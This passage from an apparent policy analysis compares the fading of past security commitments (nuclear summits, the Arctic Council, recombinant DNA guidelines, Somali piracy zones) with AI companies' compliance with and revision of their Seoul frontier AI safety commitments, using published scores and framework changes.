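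Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it impossible for the United States and Russia to keep leading the Global Initiative together. The United States and Romania started a successor, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, but Russia, China and India are not members. Russian forces also attacked nuclear sites in Ukraine and seized the Zaporizhzhia power plant. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes a wider weakening of the partnerships against nuclear terrorism in recent years.

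The break with Russia does not explain everything that happened to the pledges. No government needed Russian consent to join INFCIRC/869 or to file a form about its own uranium, and the contact group could have met without Russia. In July 2018, before the pandemic and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Holgate wrote that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. The loss of the summits probably weakened pledges that depended on attention, while the break with Russia probably did most harm to those that depended on cooperation between rivals. The two effects overlap at the IAEA, where governments usually decide by consensus, and the evidence is not enough to separate them there.

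The pandemic interrupted visits and moved money and attention toward biological threats. Success also contributed, because governments had permanently removed some of the dangers that had alarmed them. Holgate writes that the remaining dangers call for long-term risk management. In Corry's terms, a threat had become a risk, and fewer leaders had a reason to attend to it.

### Where the likeness to the AI summits fails

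The leaders had tired of the nuclear summits, agreed in advance that the 2016 meeting would be the last, and prepared a handover. The AI summits have continued under other themes, without a comparable plan for the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. Nuclear officials had nowhere to report on their pledges after the summits ended, while AI companies still had a summit to attend but were offered different commitments there.

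For most of the decade, attention to nuclear security faded, as in Downs's cycle, without anyone arguing that it had been a mistake. Ford (2019), speaking as an assistant secretary of state under President Trump, said in *Nuclear Security* that some of the summits' objectives had been too ambitious but that the summits had played "a valuable role". Vance was far more dismissive in Paris, where he criticized "hand-wringing".

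The American government's approach changed in 2025, when Trump's executive orders directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules, including those on security, to lower "barriers" to nuclear energy. This was much closer to what happened with AI, and the American score then fell by a record amount. One country's score is weak evidence, and it depends on how NTI weighs independence, but the fall suggests that an active change of priorities can do more damage in a year or two than nine years of neglect did.

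The nuclear pledges also had advantages that the Seoul commitments lack. Most came from governments, which can pass laws, ratify treaties and ship material away. When the summits ended, the IAEA already had member states, staff and published guidance, while AI has no such agency. It is also far easier for a company to rewrite a safety framework than for a country to rebuild a uranium stockpile.

Nuclear companies' promises are the nearest equivalents to the Seoul commitments, and they did worse than the governments' pledges. According to Holgate, the pledges from the industry summits appear forgotten, and a set of principles for reactor sellers, led by the Carnegie Endowment, no longer functions. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, by contrast, keeps gaining members. It offers them training and a professional certificate, which are useful whether or not leaders are paying attention.

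## Three issues whose security label was withdrawn: the Arctic, recombinant DNA and Somali piracy

The nuclear summits ended without anyone declaring that nuclear terrorism was no longer a threat. In three other cases, people with authority over an issue openly changed how others should treat it. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the Arctic from a military theatre into a region of science and trade. In 1978, American health officials began relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA, and in 2023, shipping associations stopped classing the Indian Ocean as a high-risk area for piracy.

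### The Arctic after the Murmansk speech

During the Cold War, the Arctic was the route missiles and bombers would have taken in a war between the superpowers, and submarines hid under its ice. The best-known promises of restraint came from small countries. Norway assured Moscow in 1949 that it would host no foreign bases unless it was attacked or threatened, and Norway and Denmark later refused nuclear weapons in peacetime.

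Gorbachev (1987), in *Let the North of the globe, the Arctic, become a zone*, made six proposals at a medal ceremony in the port of Murmansk on 1 October 1987. The two on arms were for a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe, which might include removing ballistic-missile submarines from the Soviet Baltic Fleet, and for talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on limiting naval and air activity in northern seas. The four civil proposals covered joint development of oil and gas, coordinated research, a common plan for protecting the environment, and the opening of the sea route along the Soviet Arctic coast to foreign ships.

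Åtland's *Mikhail Gorbachev, the Murmansk Initiative, and the Desecuritization of Interstate Relations* (2008) used the speech to study how a government can turn security issues into ordinary ones. Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* quotes him as saying that Gorbachev tried to take non-military issues off his country's security agenda and return them to "normal politics". *"Murmansk Initiatives" by M. Gorbachev and Their Implementation in the Arctic Region* (Panikar, Sokolova and Vilken, 2026) reports that Åtland also argued that cooperation on social, economic and environmental matters was a means of achieving military security.

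The speech itself put things in the opposite order. Gorbachev said the region's security problems "should be resolved above all" and spoke of the "freezing breath" of the Pentagon's Arctic strategy. So he still used threat language about navies while dropping it for fish, ice and pollution.

The arms proposals failed. Panikar and her colleagues, who worked partly from Soviet foreign ministry files, found that Finland and Sweden were the most enthusiastic, Canada and the Nordic members of NATO were cautious, and the United States in effect refused. In January 1988 the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, added details in Oslo, such as a limit of one large naval and air exercise every two years and zones closed to anti-submarine forces. That September, the Arctic countries declined to send observers to a Soviet exercise in the Baltic. Iceland proposed a conference to prepare for talks on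 naval reductions, but its NATO allies did not support it.

The research and environmental proposals did much better. According to the preface of the *Arctic Environmental Protection Strategy* (1991), officials from the eight Arctic countries first met in Rovaniemi in September 1989, on Finland's initiative. The governments adopted the strategy in June 1991. Five years later, in Ottawa, they founded the Arctic Council, which took over the strategy's four programmes on pollution monitoring, wildlife, the marine environment and emergencies. The declaration of the Arctic Council (1996) made sustainable development and environmental protection the Council's main subjects, required consensus for decisions and gave Indigenous peoples' organizations permanent seats. According to a footnote, the Council "should not deal with matters related to military security".

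The separation between civil and military matters that Gorbachev had only partly made in his speech thus became a rule. It helped that the civil subjects were cheap and that scientists wanted the cooperation for its own sake. But the speech does not fully explain the result, because preparations for an international Arctic science committee had begun in 1986, the year before it.

Some Soviet officials never accepted the change. The State Commission for Arctic Affairs worried about losing control of the northern sea route, and the Justice Ministry warned that foreign icebreakers could weaken the Soviet claim to it. Moscow then adopted rules that tightened its control over the route in the name of environmental protection. Panikar and colleagues think this reason was perhaps largely a pretext. Officials can evidently stop describing an issue as a security matter in speeches and go on defending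 the same interest on environmental grounds.

The Arctic Council worked well for about 25 years. Its members negotiated binding agreements on search and rescue (2011), oil spills (2013) and scientific cooperation (2017). David Balton, a former American Arctic official, recalls in Ophaug's *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?* (2026) that the United States and Russia led all three negotiations while they "had problems with each other". The last agreement came three years after Russia annexed Crimea.

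The Council withstood the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 less well. Russia held the chair at the time, and the other seven members stopped taking part. According to the Belfer Center's *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, a Harvard policy brief, that June they resumed the projects that did not directly involve Russia, roughly 60% of the total. From 2024 the Council's six working groups could meet again, but only online. In 2025 the members approved 41 projects for the next two years, the first new ones since the invasion, though officials describe progress as inconsistent and often slow. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Arctic Council* (2025), ministers have not met since the invasion.

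Russia has returned to security language on the Arctic. In *专家：北极理事会框架内目前不大可能开展全面对话* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the state news agency Sputnik, the Moscow researcher Irina Strelnikova explained that Russia's new Arctic strategy gives more weight to security and lists threats from NATO. She still called the Arctic Council the only multilateral platform on which the eight members interact. A Russian foreign ministry official had denied in September that Moscow wanted a substitute, according to Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026). But Russia left the similar Barents Euro-Arctic Council in 2023.

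The Belfer Center reports that delegates from the ten parties to a binding agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, including Russia, have met in person every year since it took effect in 2021. Binding law may sustain cooperation better than softer arrangements do, but the Arctic Council may have suffered more from its prominence as a symbol of friendship than from its lack of legal force, since Western governments also sit with Russian officials at the United Nations and many other bodies.

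The military threat in the Arctic had hardly fallen by the time Gorbachev spoke in 1987. It fell a few years later with the Soviet collapse and has since risen again. The Council therefore fits Hansen's category of stabilisation better than rearticulation, where she lists Gorbachev's initiative. The larger conflict stayed in the background, and the calm depended on both sides leaving it there. Similarly, Norway's old promise survived the quiet decades intact, but since 2017 Norway has let American marines train on its territory in rotation, and in 2021 it signed an agreement giving American forces wider use of several bases. The government maintains that its policy still stands because the troops are not there permanently.

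### Recombinant DNA from moratorium to routine

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms, for example by putting a virus gene into a bacterium. The technique was new in the early 1970s, and some of its inventors feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert genes from animal viruses.

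Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but as far as anyone knows, scientists kept it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger, and to keep deferring the most hazardous experiments. The organizers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes off the agenda. Like the governments at Bletchley, the scientists named no enemy and asked for no emergency powers, so in Corry's terms they were dealing with a risk.

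The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in a 1983 history that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical and of biological containment. Physical containment ranged from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building. Biological containment meant using weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, an expert body, oversaw the system. The guidelines also barred certain experiments, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

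The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they bound only the researchers who received it. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the NIH rules compulsory for all laboratories in the city in 1977. Elsewhere, private companies followed the guidelines by choice. A news item reproduced in *NIH Settlement February 16 1984* (1984), a collection from the Foundation on Economic Trends, a group critical of biotechnology, reports that industry had voluntarily agreed to go through the committee's procedures.

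The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years. It published a looser version at the end of 1978, and on 29 December it added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists, according to a briefing for Congress by the Congressional Research Service (1982). The committee discussed each proposed change and the public's comments in public session before the NIH director decided. In January 1980 the NIH used this process to lower the physical containment required for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium used in about 80% of all studies. By July 1982 the NIH had republished the whole text three times.

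By then, researchers had looked for the danger and mostly failed to find it. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12 was too weak to become an epidemic germ, and NIH experiments with a mouse virus soon also suggested that the danger was low. The technique had also become a business. Genentech scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the company sold shares to the public two years later. The 1978 guidelines required special approval for most cultures above ten litres, a rule that affected drug manufacturers far more than university laboratories.

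The order of events doesn't show whether evidence or industry pressure led officials to relax the rules, because the reassuring evidence and the commercial interest arrived together. The choice of which rules to relax first is a better clue. Officials started with K-12, the strain they had studied most, which suggests they were following the evidence. If they had simply given in to industry, they would probably have started with large-scale production, but companies still had to ask the committee for permission to scale up.

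In 1981 committee members David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code of good practice. They thought the remaining risk no longer justified compulsion. The committee at first leaned toward the idea and asked for public comment, but in February 1982 it voted to keep the guidelines compulsory while simplifying them further. Some opponents feared that towns and states would write their own rules if the national ones became voluntary. The researchers thus kept a duty partly to avoid local rules, a motive that does not depend on continued fear of the bacteria.

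Later changes moved particular questions to other authorities. From 1986, a federal policy divided most biotechnology products among the agencies that already regulated food, drugs, pesticides and plants. The committee turned to human gene therapy, and rule changes reported in 1984 required its approval before anyone with federal funding transferred recombinant DNA into a person. In a Federal Register notice (1996), the NIH proposed to reduce that role, which overlapped with drug regulation, and said it would continue to oversee other recombinant DNA research. In 2019 it ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials, renamed the committee and broadened its advisory role.

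The core of the 1976 arrangement is still in place. The NIH was still amending the guidelines in 2024, and institutions that take its money must have a local biosafety committee and follow the containment levels. The requirements have loosened, and scientists can now do most experiments under light precautions, but the process for setting those requirements remains. It proved useful again after 2011, when two laboratories made a deadly bird flu virus spread between ferrets and the alarm returned. The NIH could add containment rules for such work to the existing guidelines without holding another Asilomar conference.

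### Somali piracy and the High Risk Area

Governments treated piracy off Somalia as a security threat. In June 2008 the UN Security Council allowed foreign navies to enter Somali waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates, and the European Union, NATO and several individual countries sent warships. In 2011, the worst year, pirates attacked more than 200 ships.

Shipping companies contributed voluntarily. Their associations wrote a guide called Best Management Practices, whose fifth edition, BMP5, appeared in 2018. In it they asked ships to report their movements to naval centres, post extra lookouts, keep up speed, string razor wire along the sides and prepare a citadel, a locked space where the crew could hide until help arrived. In 2010, at the peak of the attacks, the associations also drew a High Risk Area on the chart to show where ships should take these measures, according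 to Freight News' *Indian Ocean to lose ‘high-risk’ piracy label*. They shrank the area in 2015 and again in 2019.

The same associations withdrew the label. On 22 August 2022 six of them, including the International Chamber of Shipping and the tanker owners' body Intertanko, announced that the area would end on 1 January 2023. According to the Chamber's *Shipping industry to remove the Indian Ocean High Risk Area* (2022), there had been no pirate attacks on merchant ships off Somalia since 2018. Two days later, EU NAVFOR's *Shipping Industry to Remove Indian Ocean High Risk Area* (2022) dated the last attack to 2019, when the EU naval force stopped an attempt on two fishing vessels.

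Ships were still advised to take precautions after the High Risk Area was removed. The associations' statement, in MSCIO's *Removal of the Indian Ocean High Risk Area* (2022) on the website of the EU's maritime security centre, gave shipowners four months to adapt and referred them to BMP5 for the remaining threats. EU NAVFOR promised to keep strongly recommending the BMP5 measures. A maritime insurance executive in Singapore told S&P Global (2022) that the improvement near Somalia justified the decision, but insurers in London kept their own list of dangerous waters.

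Even so, the promise had changed. Under the old arrangement, ships had a clear point, marked by a line on the chart, at which to rig razor wire and report to the navies. After January 2023, companies were to assess the threat for every voyage and decide for themselves, which gave a captain under pressure to save fuel or money more room to judge a voyage safe. The Seoul companies gave themselves the same kind of room each time they wrote "as appropriate".

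The hijackings resumed within a year. In late November 2023 gunmen, probably Somalis, seized the tanker *Central Park* in the Gulf of Aden and held it until an American destroyer intervened. On 14 December pirates took the bulk carrier *Ruen*, the first successful hijacking of a merchant ship by Somali pirates since 2017. They held it for three months, until Indian commandos freed the 17 crew and captured 35 pirates. In March 2024 another group captured the Bangladeshi ship *Abdullah* about 600 nautical miles from the Somali coast, with 23 people on board. They released it a month later, reportedly for a ransom.

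There is little evidence that crews had become careless. The *Abdullah* reportedly carried no armed guards, but the industry guide had never required them. Showing that precautions slackened after the security label was withdrawn would require comparing how many ships followed the guide in 2022 and in late 2023, and a list of hijacked ships does not include that information. Careless ships had also crossed safely during the quiet years, when nobody was hunting them.

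There are signs of carelessness well before 2023. When pirates took the small tanker *Aris 13* in March 2017, their first capture of a merchant ship in almost five years, it was sailing slowly near the Somali coast without guards. If vigilance did decline, it probably followed the fall in attacks rather than the formal removal of the area. Some crews kept up the old drill. When armed men boarded the *Lila Norfolk* in January 2024, its 21 crew locked themselves in the citadel until the Indian navy arrived. The 24 people on the tanker *Hellas Aphrodite* also locked themselves in the citadel when their ship was boarded in November 2025.

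Events in the Red Sea better explain the timing. The Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking merchant ships there in November 2023, and warships that might have watched the Somali coast went north to protect them. Much of the enforcement behind the label had ended before the industry withdrew it. NATO ended its own counter-piracy mission in 2016, and the Security Council's permission to enter Somali waters lapsed in March 2022.

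Attacks had fallen more than the pirates' ability to attack. EU NAVFOR had described piracy as "suppressed" and credited the navies and the ships' own protection. Once that pressure ends, the pirates still have their boats, weapons and backers on shore. Bourbeau and Vuori observe that security policies aim at desecuritization, since their purpose is to solve the problem that justified them. That makes success hard to judge, because attacks are rare both when precautions are working and when the danger has passed.

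### The four earlier cases compared

Recombinant DNA is the only one of these cases in which the people who relaxed the rules had tested the danger itself. They could run experiments on a weak bacterium, lower one containment level without changing the others, and raise it again. The shipping associations had only a count of attacks, which depended on the precautions they were reconsidering. Gorbachev had no evidence that the military threat had fallen and was betting that cooperation would reduce it. The evidence available to AI companies and governments is more like that of the shipping associations, since an absence of disasters may be due to caution, to luck or to a danger that was never large.

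The table adds the nuclear security summits to the three cases. These four cases cannot show how often commitments survive, because they are not a random sample. All of them are well documented because they mattered to governments, scientists or large industries for years afterwards. Forgotten commitments would have left little trace, so the list probably makes old commitments look more durable than they usually are.

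| | Nuclear security summits | Arctic | Recombinant DNA | Somali piracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ended the special treatment | Leaders, by ending the summits in 2016 | Gorbachev from 1987, then the eight Arctic governments | NIH and its advisory committee, from 1978 | Shipping associations, January 2023 |
| Form of desecuritization | Attention faded; replacement in places | Rearticulation for Hansen, though stabilisation fits the Council better | Closest to rearticulation, but from a risk rather than a threat | Presented as a solved problem; in practice closer to stabilisation |
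| Persisted | Removal of uranium; work on insider threats | Norway's base policy, until tension returned | Local biosafety committees and containment levels | Industry guidance and the EU naval mission |
| Weakened | Public reporting | Council meetings and projects after 2022; Norway's base policy since 2017 | Precautions for most experiments | Fixed zone became a judgment for each voyage; crews' vigilance uncertain |
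| Moved | Some pledges into treaties; one forum to a smaller successor | Environmental proposals into the 1991 strategy, then the Council | Moratorium into the guidelines; products and gene therapy to other regulators | BMP5 into a wider industry guide in 2025 |
| Lapsed | Contact group; industry pledges | Arms proposals, which the West never accepted | Outright bans, replaced by case-by-case approval | UN permission to enter Somali waters |
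| Rival explanation | Break with Russia; the pandemic | Soviet economic weakness; scientific cooperation already under way | Commercial pressure; fear of local laws | Houthi attacks, which drew warships away |

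## What companies did with their Seoul promises

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to trace than the precautions of ships' crews, because part of it consists of published documents.

### Who signed and who published

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original sixteen signatories on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) noted how much this increased the number of Chinese signatories just before the Paris summit. The four new signatories had three days to meet a deadline that the others had known about for almost nine months.

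METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a running index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 the index listed twelve signatories with a published safety framework and six without one. IBM and Samsung fell in between because IBM had summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

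| Home of the company | Published a safety framework | Published something less | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | — | — | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Elsewhere | Cohere (Canada), G42 (United Arab Emirates), Naver (South Korea) | Samsung (South Korea) | Mistral (France), Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) |

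Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, and none of the three Chinese ones had. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, a total that has to include IBM and Samsung. France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, but its only signatory, Mistral, had not published a framework.

Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning non-profit, publishes twice a year. Zhipu had signed a separate set of safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry, so part of its promise may have moved to a domestic forum. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed at Seoul, signed the same Chinese text. For the other companies without a framework, the failure to publish looks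 more like a lapse, though some may have stopped building frontier models, in which case the promise no longer applies to them.

The Seoul promise does not explain all twelve frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit. METR's first survey of such documents, in August 2024, covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other nine appeared over the next nine months. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve in May 2025, and METR also counted twelve that December.

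### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Publishing a framework fulfils only the opening promise of the Seoul text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve documents on nine components, several of which correspond to Seoul clauses. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine (all but Cohere, Naver and Nvidia) defined thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk, which is the core of clause II.

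Clause IV, the promise to stop, is the strongest commitment the companies made and covers both development and deployment. Ten months after the deadline, nine of the twenty signatories had published conditions for halting deployment, and eight had published conditions for halting development. Only six had published both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

METR recorded whether a component was present but not how firm it was. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure firmness in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit founded by Siméon Campos, one of the critics of the Paris programme. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.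 Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", and two others checked the scores for consistency.

The median score was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any of the four groups. Companies scored lowest in the most fundamental areas. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median for measures against loss of control over a model was 6%. Companies did best at describing who decides whether a model may go ahead, where ten scored at least 50%.

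The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, since it measures a young industry against practices that others developed over decades. The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any competitor had adopted on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall concerns steps that at least one AI company had already promised to take. G42's third-place result needs a caveat, because SaferAI helped write its framework.

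The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, so the overall grades partly reflect the institute's own policy views. The safety framework grades are a better guide to the Seoul promises, and the table sets them beside the SaferAI scores. A dash means the scorers did not cover the company.

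| Company | Signed at or after Seoul | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | — |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | — |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | — |
| Nvidia | Yes | 16% | — |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | — |
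| Naver | Yes | 10% | — |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | — |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework | F |
| Alibaba | No | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | F |

Both scorings put Anthropic and OpenAI first. They differ on Meta and Google DeepMind, mainly because SaferAI gave Meta credit for explicit commitments and marked Google DeepMind down for wording that left its options open. In the last four rows, Zhipu signed at Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet they have the same grade. The same is true of Mistral and DeepSeek. The reviewers gave almost no credit for a signature without a framework, and one dismissed such commitments as "generic".

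Neither scoring measures whether companies follow their own documents. When the Future of Life Institute asked them more than a year after the deadline, Anthropic and Meta described their frameworks as substantially implemented, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI described theirs as in progress. Nobody outside the companies could confirm these answers. Only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of compliance, and Anthropic's review covers procedure, not whether the safeguards work.

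Clause I calls for risk assessment before deployment. The institute found that OpenAI completed some external testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. Whether that breaks the clause depends on whether "deployment" includes use by a company's own staff, and the Seoul text can be read either way.

### Google's late documentation and the parliamentarians' letter

The best-known accusation that a company had broken its Seoul promises was against Google. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google published a short card about three weeks later and a longer report at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments.

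Google replied that it was honouring its Seoul commitments, and it had earlier explained the delay by calling the first release experimental. Clause VII of the Seoul text requires public transparency about how a company assesses risks, but it sets no date and does not mention model cards. But the signatories had also endorsed public reporting of what their models can and cannot do, and a late report is of little use to people already using the model. The parliamentarians' reading is the more natural one, although the breach was a delay of weeks and not a refusal.

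xAI offers a clearer case. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a reason not to equate a good framework with good practice.

The British letter also showed that some parliamentarians were still paying attention to the commitments six months after Paris. They had no power to penalize Google, but they could cite a text with its name on it, and anyone could see that the paperwork they complained about was late.

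### Five revisions

Between April 2025 and April 2026, the five American companies with the most capable models all changed their frameworks. The table shows the clauses that critics objected to most.

| Company and date of change | Clause before | Clause after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Would not release a model with more than "medium" risk | May release a "high" risk model with safeguards, and would consider a "critical" one if a rival had released something similar |
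| xAI, August 2025 | Would have outsiders test its safeguards; would notify law enforcement immediately | May give outsiders unredacted documents; may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, by December 2025 | Will update the safety case for a model; no mention of rivals in deployment decisions | May update it "if deemed necessary"; may compare the added risk with that of rivals' models |
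| Anthropic, February 2026 | Would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | Would consider a pause, depending partly on competitors |
| Meta, April 2026 | Would stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk | A weaker commitment to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers |

**OpenAI.** The first part of OpenAI's change is smaller than it looks, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the new one requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger before a "high" model is released. The exception for rivals is the larger change, and Fortune (2025) reported that it extended even to models in the "critical" category. Under OpenAI's conditions, an adjustment must not raise the overall risk of severe harm, the company must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's.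 OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It said it would address political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". The old framework had covered the risk of a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their beliefs, and he thought the need for society to act did not excuse OpenAI from acting too.

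**xAI.** Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft safety framework from February 2025 with the final version from that August. In the final version, xAI tended to replace "would" with "may", and it removed specific thresholds for what its models could do. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. xAI kept numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no specific person had the authority to act on them.

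Google DeepMind's edits were individually small. Its earlier framework defined one danger level as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The later version compares the pace with "historical rates" instead. It also replaces the names of three councils that reviewed safety decisions with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind also widened its coverage to include risks such as large-scale manipulation and, later, models in internal use. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI gave a clear justification for its changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that some edits may reflect honest learning, or may shorten the public document without changing practice, but that outsiders cannot tell.

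*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the British research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in the 24 February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy had defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The promise was already conditional, because the previous version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor without equivalent safeguards reached that level first.

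Anthropic was more open about its reasons than the others. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with provision for outside review, and its board must approve any decision in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute still judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

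**Meta.** Meta's framework became stricter in one respect. The 2025 version set the critical threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while the April 2026 version requires only that continued development could contribute substantially to one. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers. The reviewers still faulted Meta for backsliding on the pause, not disclosing its thresholds for biological and chemical risks, and giving its board no power over deployment.

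The Seoul commitments include a condition that companies explain any changes publicly. Anthropic made the largest retreat but followed this condition most closely, explaining its changes at length, while Google DeepMind and xAI made smaller changes without explaining them. However, clause IV contains no exception for competitors, so a framework that makes the pause depend on what rivals do is a weaker commitment than the Seoul text, however well the company explains it.

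Critics mainly worry that these exceptions reinforce one another. If each company measures its risk against what others have released, one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counters that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage without making anyone safer, because its rivals would release similar models anyway. Both arguments support an agreement that binds several companies at once. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on their competitors stopping too, under terms that outsiders could verify. In December 2025, six companies had covered both halves of clause IV. Four of them had weakened their coverage by the following summer, leaving only G42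 and Microsoft.

### A deadline and a change of theme in the same week

All five revisions came after the Paris summit, and as far as the counts show, almost no company published a first framework after it. The summit was the deadline for publishing, and the public loss of interest in safety came the same week, when the theme changed from safety to action. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the change of theme caused either pattern.

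The counts for August 2024, May 2025 and December 2025 give a rough publication rate. A civil society tracker checked the sixteen original signatories after the deadline and found ten at least partly compliant. METR's list also includes ten of the sixteen, so the nine later frameworks probably came out by the end of February 2025.

| Period | Months | New frameworks | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
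| September 2023 to August 2024 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| September 2024 to February 2025 | 6 | Up to 9 | Up to 1.5 |
| March to December 2025 | 10 | None, or a few by May | Close to 0 |

Companies published twelve frameworks in the eighteen months to February 2025, or 0.67 a month, and almost none in the next ten months. This fall proves little, partly because activity tends to bunch up before a deadline, so the rate would have dropped in March whatever the summit had been called.

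A company also publishes its first framework only once, so the rate of first publications can fall even when every company complies. By March, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. If all six companies on METR's list of non-publishers had published theirs by December, the rate would have been 0.6 a month, still lower than before.

The third reason is that few new frameworks were likely in those ten months anyway. In the year before the rush, three of the twenty companies published a framework, a rate of 0.0125 per company per month. At that rate, the eight remaining companies would have published one between March and December 2025 (8 × 10 × 0.0125 = 1). When the expected number is one, there is about a 37% chance of seeing none. The eight were also the least willing or least able of the twenty, which makes none even more likely.

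The dates of the revisions are also weak evidence. xAI could not have weakened its framework before Paris because it had only just published it, and Meta was in much the same position. Anthropic's framework is old enough to compare the periods before and after the summit, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists one new version in the seventeen months before and seven in the seventeen months after. Five of those seven date from February 2026 or later, a year after Paris, so something more recent must account for most of the revisions.

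### Competition, American politics and more capable models

Competition is the explanation with the best direct evidence. Anthropic named it as a reason, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added clauses about rivals to their rules. A company that had merely lost interest in safety because governments had would not need such a clause.

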